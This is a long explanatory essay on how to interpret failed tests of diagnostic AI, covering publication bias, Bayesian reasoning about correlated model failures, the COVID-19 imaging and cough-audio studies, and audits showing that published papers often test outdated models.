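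Suppose hospitals use a product and believe its sensitivity is 5 points above the minimum they need, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A new test with a standard error of 5 points puts the sensitivity 8 points below the minimum. The belief and the test are equally precise, so the hospitals' new estimate is halfway between them, at 1.5 points below the minimum. They should stop using the product, and the journal should publish the result if the benefit of publishing is worth the cost.

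If the test had a quarter as many patients, its standard error would be 10 points. The same finding would lower the hospitals' estimate only to 2.4 points above the minimum, so they would keep the product and the journal should reject the paper.

Finally, suppose no hospital uses the product and all of them already expect it to be inadequate. Even a large test confirming this would change nothing, so the rule implies that the journal should reject the paper too. Under this rule, journals would therefore favour papers like the 2021 study of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model and reject most papers about failed prototypes.

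Frankel and Kasy describe several limits to this conclusion. They prove that published estimates are biased if publication depends on what a study found. To avoid this bias, a journal would have to select studies by their precision alone.

Frankel and Kasy also consider the case where more studies will follow. A precise study that changes no decision today can then be worth publishing, because it stops people from overreacting to a later, noisier one. This fits diagnostic AI well. A hospital that rightly avoids a product may later see a small, favourable study from the vendor, and a large published study showing that the product failed would help keep the hospital from overreacting. Frankel and Kasy add that such studies are also more useful because different readers can face different decisions.

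de Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, made a different argument, based on a simulation. They imagined researchers who repeatedly measure the same effect, whose true size is 0.3, with 50 participants in each study. Under one policy, journals publish every study. Under the other, they publish only studies that differ significantly from the average of the papers so far. After 40 papers, the selective literature was as accurate as 68 papers under the open policy.

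But producing those 40 selectively published papers took about 704 studies. If journals had published all 704, the combined estimate would have been about three times as precise. The method also depends on researchers trying to overturn the current average. When the simulated researchers published any result that differed significantly from zero, the estimate settled at about 0.4 instead of 0.3. De Winter and Happee doubted that many fields correct themselves the way their model assumes, and did not recommend selective publication in practice.

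van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, ran the same simulation again and disagreed. De Winter and Happee had measured accuracy across 5,000 simulated literatures, but a real reader has only one. From the 40 papers in a single literature, a reader would calculate a standard error of 0.051 under the selective policy and 0.023 under the open one. The selective journals print only extreme results, so the effect seems to vary from study to study when it doesn't.

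Van Assen and colleagues also simulated researchers studying an effect that doesn't exist, who stop running studies once they are sure the effect is negligible. The simulated researchers needed about four studies under the open policy and 114 under the selective policy, of which about eight were published.

Under the selective policy, journals might publish tests that found a diagnostic product's sensitivity to be 50% or 90%, but not those that found 70%. Hospitals might then look for differences in patients or machines to explain a pattern that selective publication created.

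The disagreement is mostly about which resource is scarce. De Winter and Happee counted papers, because readers have limited time. Van Assen and colleagues counted studies, because data are expensive, and they noted that a pooled analysis saves readers from comparing many papers. Tests of diagnostic AI depend on confirmed diagnoses, which are expensive, so the second argument is stronger here. The two models that favour selection don't support publishing only successes, since under both, a journal would publish a precise failure that contradicted a product's good reputation.

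### Too many weak papers

A flood of poor negative studies is still a risk, since anyone can give a chatbot 20 questions, record a bad score and write it up. Van Assen and colleagues doubt that extra papers do much harm, because pooled analyses can combine them, but this works only if the studies are unbiased and describe their methods in enough detail.

Mlinarić and colleagues say that journals should either reject negative studies that were too small to detect an effect or make the studies' limits clear to readers. They cite a finding that only 30% of the negative studies in prominent medical journals reported a calculation of the sample size or the chance of detecting an effect. They also oppose journals that accept only negative results, because this replaces one bias with another.

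In an extension of their model, Frankel and Kasy let researchers choose the size of their studies. A journal's best policy was then to reject imprecise studies regardless of their results and accept precise ones more readily, which encourages larger studies.

A small study that doesn't deserve a paper can still contain useful data. If ten hospitals each test the same product on 14 cancers, none of them learns much about its sensitivity. Together they have 140 cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about eight percentage points. But nobody can combine the results if the hospitals don't release them.

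### Which failures deserve a paper?

A failure deserves a full paper if it could change what hospitals or developers do. The clearest case is when hospitals are using or considering a product and a test is precise enough to show that it falls short, as in the Sheffield and Michigan studies. A comparison of several products also deserves a paper, which should include every score because the low scores help readers interpret the high ones. The failure of an unreleased system deserves one too if the researchers can explain it, since other developers may be about to make the same mistake.

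A public registry entry is enough for most other sound tests. These include tests of products that few hospitals use, tests that only confirm earlier results, small inconclusive tests, and tests of versions that a company tried on patients' scans and then dropped. An entry can be much shorter than a paper, as long as it identifies the system, the patients and the reference standard, and gives the counts of flagged and unflagged patients with and without the disease. A hospital that has done the test already has this information. Other researchers can use it to pool results and correct the best scores for luck.

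Some failures don't need to be reported. After an invalid test, the team should fix the fault and run the test again. Developers don't need to report every trial run on their own development data if the score they publish comes from new patients. If they publish the best of their trial runs instead, they should say how many there were. A bad score from asking a chatbot a few questions is not worth keeping if there is no record of the version or the wording, because nobody could repeat the test or combine it with another.

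## What does one system's failure show about the others?

Even when a failure deserves a full paper, it comes from testing one version of one product. Many readers want to know something broader, such as whether AI can do the job at all. How much they can conclude from one failure depends on the exact claim they have in mind.

### "Some system can" and "every system can"

One success in a sound test proves that some AI system can detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and another system's failure cannot refute that. A single failure refutes the claim that every system can do so, and proving that claim would require a success from every system.

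In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five AI models on 432 chest X-rays that showed a collapsed lung and 432 that did not. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical one, missed all 432 collapsed lungs. MedGemma found 38% of them and Lingshu found 67%, and Lingshu wrongly flagged only about 14% of the X-rays without one.

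Lingshu's result shows that the task is possible, though Kale and Bajwa would have had good grounds for pessimism if they had tested only Qwen. Qwen still found nothing when they reworded the question, sent the X-rays at full size or kept only patients with no other findings. A version about ten times as large found 4%.

The philosopher Karl Popper drew attention to this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place doesn't prove that none exist. Popper considered a bare claim that something exists unscientific, because no observation could show it to be false. But such a claim can become testable as part of a theory. For example, chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties.

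One system's failure can't refute the claim that some AI system can find lung cancer on chest X-rays, because another system might still succeed. A claim can be refuted if it is specific enough, such as a vendor's promise that version 3 of its software has a sensitivity of 85% on patients referred by family doctors. A reviewer's claim that at least one of the 14 products NICE looked at is good enough could also be refuted, since someone could test all 14.

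People rarely state their claims about AI this carefully, so it helps to translate them first:

| Claim | What it means | One sound failure | One sound success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can find lung cancer on chest X-rays | Some system can | Does not refute it | Proves it |
| AI cannot find lung cancer on chest X-rays | No system can | Supports it a little | Refutes it |
| Any approved lung cancer software is good enough | Every approved system is | Refutes it | Supports it a little |
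| AI is bad at finding lung cancer | Most systems are | Supports it | Weakens it |

Samsung's software had regulatory approval when it did badly in Sheffield, so approval doesn't guarantee that a product is good enough for patients like Sheffield's. The result doesn't show that AI can't find lung cancer, because one product's performance, good or bad, isn't enough to judge the others.

"AI is bad at finding lung cancer" is the hardest of the four claims to interpret. Like "dogs have four legs", it can be true despite exceptions, and it doesn't specify how many there are. A critic who hears about a good product can reply that the claim was only about most products, though many readers will have taken it to mean all of them.

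### What a failure does to the odds

Failures can't disprove the claim that some system can do a task, but they can make it less likely. How much less likely depends on how often a system that can do the task would still fail.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a task is beyond every current system, and that otherwise each system has a 20% chance of succeeding. Now imagine testing one system on each of 200 such tasks. On average, 100 of the tasks are beyond every current system, and all of those tests fail. Of the other 100 tests, 80 fail. After one failure, the probability that the task is beyond every current system is 100 ÷ 180, or 56%. It rises by only six points because the system would probably have failed even if the task were possible.

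If researchers test seven such systems and their failures are independent, the chance that all seven fail at a possible task is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. All seven would then fail at about 21 of the 100 possible tasks and all 100 impossible ones, so the probability that a task is impossible when all seven fail at it is 100 ÷ 121, or about 83%.

The strongest system available might have a 70% chance of succeeding at a possible task. Given 100 possible tasks and 100 impossible ones, it would fail at 30 of the possible ones and all of the impossible ones. If a task is equally likely to be either, one failure by this system raises the probability that the task is impossible from 50% to 100 ÷ 130, or 77%. That is as much evidence as five or six independent failures by weaker systems that each have about a 20% chance of succeeding at a possible task.

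The calculation changes again if an author tests seven strong systems and reports one failure without mentioning the other six results. All seven succeed on a possible task only about 8% of the time (0.7 to the seventh power), so the author has a failure to report on 92 of the 100 possible tasks. The probability that the task is impossible is then 100 ÷ 192, or 52%, barely higher than the 50% the reader started with.

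| What the reader knows | Possible tasks (of 100) that give this result | Probability that the task is beyond all current systems |
|---|---|---|
| One weaker system failed | 80 | 56% |
| Seven weaker systems all failed | 21 | 83% |
| The strongest system failed | 30 | 77% |
| One failure, picked from seven strong systems | 92 | 52% |

The six missing results would have nearly settled whether the task is possible. One success among the seven strong systems would prove that it is, and if it is possible, at least one of them almost certainly succeeded. If all seven failed, the probability that the task is beyond them would be above 99.9%.

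The general rule is that if *p* is the probability before the test, and *L* is the chance of getting the same report when the task is possible, the new probability is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *L*)

The starting figure of 50% is a judgement. Radiologists find many lung cancers on chest X-rays, so a reader might think it only 10% likely that the task is beyond all current software. One failure by a weaker system would then raise the probability to 12%, seven such failures to 35%, and one failure by the strongest system to 27%.

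The 20% and 70% are also judgements, and readers should choose them before seeing the result. If the researchers used an old or cheap model, the lower figure is probably closer. Readers should also allow for faults in the test. If a test wrongly fails a good system one time in ten, a failure by the strongest system raises the probability from 50% to 73% instead of 77%.

### Systems that fail together

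The 83% figure is based on the assumption that the seven systems fail independently. But several companies may adapt the same base model, a large model that they train further for their own purposes, or train on the same public collection of scans. Their products may then have the same weaknesses, so after one product fails, a failure by another is less surprising and is weaker evidence.

If three of the seven products always succeed or fail together because they share a base model, the test gives only five independent results and the probability falls from 83% to 75%. If all seven always succeed or fail together, the probability is 56%, the same as for a single failure.

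Most systems are only partly alike. Statisticians estimate how many independent systems a group is worth with the formula

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of systems and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, applied the formula to 21 set-ups of AI models that judged whether labels were correct. The correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two.

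With a correlation of 0.36, seven diagnostic systems would count as about 2.2 independent ones, and seven failures would raise the probability to about 62%. This figure is rough because the formula is meant for averages. The beta-binomial model, a common way to describe correlated yes-or-no results, gives 67%.

Using models from different companies helps only partly. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and still 0.34 between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did the most accurate models, even across companies.

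AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. If several leading models fail the same test, their failures may therefore be little more informative than one model's failure.

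None of these studies tested diagnosis. They also measured errors on single questions, while the calculation depends on how often whole systems succeed or fail at a task together. Kale and Bajwa's study is closer to what a hospital would want to know. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu are both versions of Qwen2.5-VL with further training on medical data. Like Qwen, HuatuoGPT-Vision failed to find collapsed lungs, but Lingshu found most of them. A shared base model is a reason to expect related failures, but it didn't guarantee them here. The larger Qwen model's failure, though, added little to what the smaller one's had shown.

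### When the cause is shared

One system's failure can sometimes show a lot about others, depending on why it happened. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton discusses the similar problem of why a scientist can sometimes generalise from one sample.

Marie Curie extracted only specks of radium chloride, but she and the physicist Ernest Rutherford described the form of its crystals as a fact about the substance. They could do this because chemists already knew that crystals of a given salt have regular properties. The exact shape of a single crystal would have been a poor basis for generalising, since table salt, for example, usually forms cubes but can form octahedra when urea is present. Norton concludes that facts about the subject justify a generalisation, and that no universal rule of the form "some are, so all are" can.

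One diagnostic system's failure applies to other systems only to the extent that they share its cause. A failure that occurred because a hospital set one product's alert threshold badly has no bearing on other products, but if the X-rays don't contain the necessary information, every system that reads them has the same problem.

#### Missing information

The consultant who re-examined Sheffield's 92 lung cancer X-rays could not see the cancer on 17 of them. The software flagged five of the 17, but its high rate of false alarms could explain that. Other products would probably also miss most of these cancers, though software might pick up patterns that people can't see.

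Lingshu's results on the same images show that the X-rays contain enough information to detect many collapsed lungs, so Qwen's failure must have another cause. To find it, Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers from which Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision produce their answers, using a second collection of X-rays on which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. The classifier separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung with an AUC of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, although both models had answered "no" every time. So some of the information had reached the models without affecting their answers. This is a fault in those two models and gives no reason to doubt others.

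#### Flawed labels

Wrong or misleading labels can affect every system that learns from them. ChestX-ray14, the first collection that Kale and Bajwa used, has labels that software extracted from radiology reports. Some of its "collapsed lung" X-rays show patients after treatment, with a drainage tube in the chest. A system trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube, which an untreated patient does not have.

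Kale and Bajwa found signs of this problem. For Lingshu, the AUC of their simple classifier fell from 0.79 to 0.60 when they kept only collapsed-lung X-rays without a visible tube. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 92 of these X-rays, and an AI model had selected them. On the second collection, where the tube could not have determined the label, the AUC was 0.85.

Errors in a test's answer key also make systems appear to fail together, since a correct answer counts as wrong for all of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this after 15 models made similar errors on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed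 the models' average errors by only about 5%, so the answer key was not the main cause. A team that finds every diagnostic system failing on the same patients should check the answer key before blaming the systems.

### What did the COVID-19 imaging review condemn?

The review of COVID-19 models that Karl and colleagues cite documents a large collective failure in diagnostic AI. Michael Roberts, a mathematician at Cambridge, and his colleagues published it in 2021. According to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, they searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. An initial screening cut the 2,212 papers to 415, and a quality check cut those to 62. They judged that none of the 62 described a model fit for clinical use.

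If 62 systems, each with a 20% chance of success, had failed independently at a possible task, the odds against it would have been about a million to one. The review might therefore look like near proof that AI cannot detect COVID-19 on a chest scan. It is nothing of the kind, because Roberts and colleagues were assessing how the researchers had built and tested the models, and found these faults:

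- Several teams trained their models on scans of adults with COVID-19 and scans of children without it. Such a model can score well by telling adults from children.
- Some teams tested their models on the data they had trained them on.
- Others used what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets", which people had merged from older public collections until nobody could reproduce the original results.

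According to VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis*, only one in five of the models came with public code.

A model from a paper with faults like these is unfit for clinical use whether or not AI can detect COVID-19. So *L* is close to 1 in the formula, and the probability that the task is impossible stays near 50% however many such papers there are. The review criticized how the research was done in 2020 and limited its verdict to the models "in their current reported form". James Rudd, one of its authors, said that the early studies showed promise.

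The review was also weak evidence against the methods, mainly neural networks. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built in the usual way owed most of their performance to shortcuts, features that correlate with the diagnosis in the training data but are not signs of the disease. This was partly because the positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, although models can learn shortcuts from better-collected data too. A better network trained on the same images could have learned the same shortcuts. External validation may not reveal the problem, since the outside data can contain the same shortcuts. *From Hume to Wuhan* argues that the trouble began earlier, because many teams lacked the medical knowledge to formulate the problem properly.

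#### What researchers have found since

In *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans*, Jaiswal, Fervers and colleagues (2025) retested three networks from 2020 whose developers had reported accuracies or AUCs above 90%. They trained all three on the same 991 scans and tested them on 600 others from six centres in China and Germany. Every patient had either COVID-19 or another kind of pneumonia.

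The three networks had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.86. They detected between 58% and 68% of the COVID-19 cases, with a specificity of 86% to 91%. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Jaiswal and colleagues concluded that the training data mattered more than the design of the network. They suggested that some of the higher original scores came from including healthy people, who are easier to tell apart from COVID-19 patients.

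The three networks' results suggest that the images also limited their scores, because COVID-19 and other pneumonias can look alike on CT. But all three networks learned from the same scans, so the study can't show whether more varied scans would have raised the scores or whether CT images contain too little information for a much better result.

Results in the wider literature are generally better than in this test. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* cites a pooled analysis with an AUC of 0.96 for distinguishing COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Pooling studies reduces the effect of luck but does not remove a bias they share, so the retest by Jaiswal and colleagues is probably a better guide. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging*, a more recent review, found that AI can match human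 readers in controlled settings but often does worse in external validation.

Some later teams did follow good practice. *Development and external validation of a mixed-effects deep learning model* describes a COVID-19 model that its developers built according to reporting guidelines and tested on outside data. However, the model separates COVID-19 patients from healthy people, which is the easier task, and its developers say it still needs a prospective study.

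AI can detect some COVID-19 cases from medical images. The networks that Jaiswal and colleagues tested might help a radiologist, but they missed about a third or more of the cases. Laboratory tests have also made detecting the disease from images less urgent, so researchers may never establish how well AI could have done it.

#### Coughs and voices

Research on detecting COVID-19 from recorded coughs, breathing and speech had a similar history, but the evidence against the task is stronger. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 published papers that reported promising results, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 had the virus, and trained several kinds of AI on them. The best model had an AUC of 0.85.

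Most participants had taken a test because they had symptoms, so symptoms and infection went together much more closely among them than in the general public. An AI system could score well by detecting an ordinary cough. When Coppock and colleagues compared infected and uninfected people of the same age, gender and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.62. They attribute part of the remaining performance to other differences between the groups.

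In a simulation of screening the general public, a program that used only people's reported symptoms, age and gender had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.73 for the audio system. On another team's recordings, that team's own neural network had an AUC of 0.66, against 0.81 for symptoms.

The failure of the systems that Coppock and colleagues tested casts doubt on other studies too, because its cause affects any study that recruits people through their symptoms. Most of the evidence that COVID-19 has a distinctive sound came from papers whose high scores the symptoms could explain, so those scores don't prove that audio can detect the disease. COVID-19 may still have a distinctive sound, but supporters of the method would need to show that audio adds useful information to a questionnaire among people who were not selected by symptoms.

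### Is the typical product a fairer test?

A serious objection to spending so much effort on what at least one system can do is that patients get the system their hospital bought rather than the best one in existence. If most products are poor, many patients will get a poor one. On this view, a field should be judged by its typical product.

The typical model can be far worse than the best. On the second collection of X-rays, Lingshu found 86% of the collapsed lungs, though it also wrongly flagged 25% of the other patients. MedGemma found 47%, and the remaining three models found none, so the average was 27% and the median was zero. These are fairly small models that anyone can study, so the figures don't describe the products hospitals buy, but they show how much the choice of summary matters. The 86% shows developers that the task is possible, but a patient whose hospital had picked one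 of the five at random would have had a 60% chance of getting a model that found none of the collapsed lungs.

But researchers have to test a fair sample to learn how the typical product performs, and a published failure is rarely a fair sample. Suppose a reader has no idea what share of products is inadequate and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. The probability that more than half are inadequate is then 50%. If researchers choose one product at random and it fails, the probability rises to 75%. If they test seven products and report only that at least one failed, it rises only to 57%.

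So the failure of a fairly chosen system can be good evidence about most products, even when it is weak evidence that no system can do the task. Comparing every product on the market would be better, but even the Sheffield team compared only seven.

A count of products also ignores how many patients each one affects. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, so its poor results applied to the care of a very large number of people. Ten other models that no hospital used, good or bad, would not have changed that. Judging a field by what patients get therefore means weighting each product by its use, but vendors rarely publish usage figures.

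The quality of the typical product in use also depends on what buyers know. If hospitals learn which products fail and stop buying them, patient care can improve without any new technology. A health minister deciding whether to pay for AI in every hospital should look at the products hospitals are likely to buy and how well hospitals can tell the good ones from the bad. The typical product is a much worse guide for a researcher deciding whether a task is worth attempting, because one sound success shows that the task is possible.

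## How often do papers on one model speak for AI as a whole?

Researchers who test one or two AI models often publish conclusions about AI models in general. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) criticized this habit in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Several studies had recently shown that popular systems were much more fragile than their published scores suggested. Bowman thought these studies were valuable, but that many of the papers citing them described AI as less capable than it was, which he called underclaiming.

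A researcher can understate what AI can do even when every number is accurate. For example, they might cite an old or weak system's failure as a limit of current systems, or treat a low score on deliberately difficult cases as a measure of general ability.

### Old failures cited as current limits

Bowman's main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang. They wrote a program that added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a passage. The added sentences fooled AI systems but not people, and the best system's score fell from 81 out of 100 to 39.

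By 2019, a newer model called XLNet scored 89 on the original test and 69 on the altered one, where the 2017 result had been 39. Papers published in 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". The systems that Jia and Liang tested had not been pretrained on a large body of general text before learning the task, a step that has since become standard. XLNet still lost 20 points on the altered test, so the warning that misleading text could confuse AI remained true in 2019, but the 2017 figures exaggerated the problem.

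Studies of a model's weaknesses tend to appear long after the model does. Bowman sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a 2018 model from Google. The median delay was nearly three years, though it was two years in a similar check of a conference later that year.

The delay mattered because models were improving quickly. On a test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than random guessing, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. The two models work with almost the same code, so the researchers could have tested both with little extra effort. Anyone reviewing such papers will find the failures of old models alongside the successes of new ones, and may wrongly doubt the successes because of the failures.

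A theoretical argument can turn into a claim about performance in the same way. In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. By that definition, a program could translate perfectly without grasping meaning, so the argument doesn't predict how well a model will do on a written test. Bowman found later papers that cited the argument as if it did.

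### Test cases chosen because a model got them wrong

Some benchmark makers ask people to write questions while a model answers them, and keep only the questions the model gets wrong. Even if that model rarely makes mistakes, it will score 0% on the resulting benchmark.

Suppose model A gives the right diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 case descriptions, and a team builds a benchmark from the 100 it got wrong. Model A scores 0% on this benchmark. Model B also gets 900 of the original 1,000 right, but its score on the benchmark depends on which cases it gets wrong:

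- If its mistakes are unrelated to A's, it scores about 90%.
- If half of its mistakes are on the same cases as A's, it scores 50%.
- If it makes exactly the same mistakes as A, it scores 0%.

B is equally accurate in all three situations. The benchmark measures how closely B resembles A, but it gives little information about how often either would be right in a clinic.

Bowman points out that many language questions have no agreed answer, so a careful expert will sometimes disagree with the majority. The expert would score 0% on a benchmark made up only of the questions where they disagreed. Medical benchmarks have the same weakness if a panel's majority vote decides the correct diagnosis.

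Bowman accepts that these collections help researchers find the limits of models and training data, but he objects to citing the raw scores as measures of ability. One paper, for example, used results from one of these collections to claim that language models ignore negation. The scores are most misleading when the makers chose the cases using the tested model or a close relative, and less so when they used an unrelated model.

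### Why understating AI's abilities does harm

Bowman considered hype a real problem because it can lead people to use unreliable systems where mistakes do serious damage. He believed it was worst in company publicity and the media, but he also criticised a well-known research paper that claimed AI had matched human translators. He thought better tests and more careful writing would reduce both hype and exaggerated claims about AI's failures.

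His first reason for worrying about underclaiming is that a field with a false picture of its systems will waste time on problems it no longer has and lose the trust of funders, journalists and companies.

Losing that trust makes real harms harder to prevent. Some researchers may stress a system's limits to discourage its use, but Bowman thought this would backfire. For example, a doctor who has seen a chatbot suggest several correct diagnoses will probably ignore a paper saying that chatbots can't diagnose. The doctor may then also ignore a better-supported warning from the same researchers, such as that the chatbot does worse for one group of patients.

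Bowman's other reason is that governments and researchers need time to prepare for AI's effects, and they will start too late if papers understate what it can already do. He expected language systems to transform medicine, education and law, and took seriously the possibility that much more capable AI could be catastrophically dangerous.

These arguments are plausible, but Bowman's evidence that underclaiming is common came from chosen examples and small samples. Larger audits have since measured parts of the problem.

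### How many abstracts speak for AI in general?

The largest audit, by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers 18,574 papers that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other areas. Most of the papers were published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model read each title and abstract and judged whether the conclusion was about the models tested or about AI as a class.

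They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts made a class-level claim. The AI reader found such claims in only about 42%. In a sample of 231 papers labelled by two people, it caught about three quarters of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. If half of all abstracts made such claims, it would flag about 40%, so a count of 42% implies a true share slightly above half. The estimate depends on what the labellers counted as a class-level claim, and would be 50.2% using only one labeller's judgements and 58.6% using only the other's.

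The odds that a paper on one model makes a claim about AI as a whole rise by about 23% with each year of publication. In the human-labelled sample, 42.4% of papers from 2022 to 2024 made such a claim, compared with 59.9% of those from 2025 and 2026.

Some of these claims are justified. The count gives equal weight to a conclusion about AI based on many leading models and one based on a single cheap model. It also includes favourable claims, such as that AI shows promise for teaching.

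A stricter count gives a better idea of how often the evidence is weak. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers with all of the following faults:

- The best model tested was at least one generation behind the best available.
- The researchers used only basic settings, or did not report whether reasoning or tools such as web search were on.
- The conclusion was about AI in general, and the researchers had not compared the model with people.

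In medicine, law, education and science, 8.9% of the papers had all three faults. The share rises to 36.8% if either half of the last fault counts. The true rate of poorly supported claims about AI as a whole probably lies between 8.9% and 52.5%, and the audit can't narrow that range.

### How far behind were the tested models?

Gringras and Salahshoor measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and general knowledge. A statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 150, but only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Models one generation apart differ by about 12 points.

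In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of the test, a gap of slightly less than one generation. About 17% of papers tested the best model available. The gap has been widening by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the test took place. Of the 4,757 papers available to the audit in full text, only 18.4% gave a date. The share was 28% in medicine, and 50.9% in an earlier study of leading medical journals. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 3.83 points if they had assumed a full year, and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay.

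Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully. The evidence that papers lag is strong, but the claim that they lag by almost a generation depends on the assumed delay.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The audit classified the best model tested in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as GPT-3.5, released in 2022, or an older model. Only 207 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave the name only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5, though some of the researchers must have used a newer model. A more generous reading of the name lowers the overall gap only to about nine points.

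### Do the failures come from weaker models?

If researchers who reported failures had tested weaker models than those who reported successes, their choice of model could explain many of the failures. Gringras and Salahshoor tested for this "valence asymmetry" by comparing the capability gaps of papers with negative and positive conclusions, allowing for field, year and journal. They had expected the negative papers to have larger gaps.

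They found no such difference. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best models, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. The AI reader's labels for positive and negative conclusions matched the human labels less well than planned, so the analysis could have missed a small difference. But a large one is unlikely, and critics can't assume that negative papers tested especially weak models.

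When two papers test equally old models, a success is better evidence about current models than a failure. Bowman notes that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation to the next and try to remove failures. If a 2023 model passed a test, its successors will probably pass too, but if it failed, they may or may not.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a paper's conclusions can be true even if it tested a model well behind the frontier. They didn't rerun any of the experiments, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. A model can be ten points behind on a general scale and fail a diagnostic task for a reason that also applies to the best model, such as missing information in the case description. The scale is also of little use for judging specialised medical products. Developers had not adapted any of the papers' main models for clinical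 use, so the findings don't apply to chest X-ray software like the products tested in Sheffield.

### How old were the models?

Gabashvili's audit (2026), *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured the age of the models tested rather than their capability. It covered 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with some standard. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 474 days at publication. Among 2026 papers whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor.

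Gabashvili cites a similar analysis by Kim, Landman and Sundaram of 5,343 medical papers. The median age was 14.2 months, and 94% of the papers covered models that had newer releases. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 papers and reports by hand and found a median of 281 days. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average delay in medical papers grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

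| Audit | Papers measured | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 | Capability gap at the time of the test | Median 10.45 points |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 | Age of newest model at publication | Median 15.6 months |
| Kim, Landman and Sundaram | 5,343, all medical | Age of newest model at publication | Median 14.2 months |
| Iacono | 40 | Age of newest model at publication | Median 9.2 months |
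| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775, all medical | Time from newest named release to publication | Mean 18 months in mid-2026 |

Judging how outdated a model is by its age or by its capability can give different results, because companies often release a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one together. A team that tests the cheaper one on release day has a model of age zero that may be many points behind the best. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap at the time of the test, so their figure excludes any further delay before publication.

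Estimates of model age differ mostly because the studies cover different papers. Preprints tend to test newer models than journal articles, and they made up 35% of Iacono's collection but only 8% of Gabashvili's. Iacono also chose the 40 records to cover a wide range of topics, so the collection can't show how common anything is. When Gabashvili counted only health-related papers, the median age was 14.2 months, the same as Kim, Landman and Sundaram found. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report a mean, which a minority of papers on very old models can raise, and they included reviews, which tend to discuss older models.

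### Good reasons to test an older model

Researchers can reasonably reply that careful studies take time, as Bowman accepts. In Gabashvili's data, most of the delay occurs before a journal receives the paper. Among 545 articles with usable dates, the model was a median of 299 days old when the manuscript arrived, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after their model's successor was released, 80.6% were also submitted after that release. Faster peer review would therefore help only a little.

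The 299 days include the research itself, which fits the defence, but also any time the model had been on the market before the team chose it. If careful work were the main cause, complex evaluations should involve older models than basic ones, but the medians were almost the same, at 275 and 265.5 days. Studies with human judges used somewhat older models than automated ones, but the gap could be due to chance, and Gabashvili could classify only 40% of the studies by type of judge.

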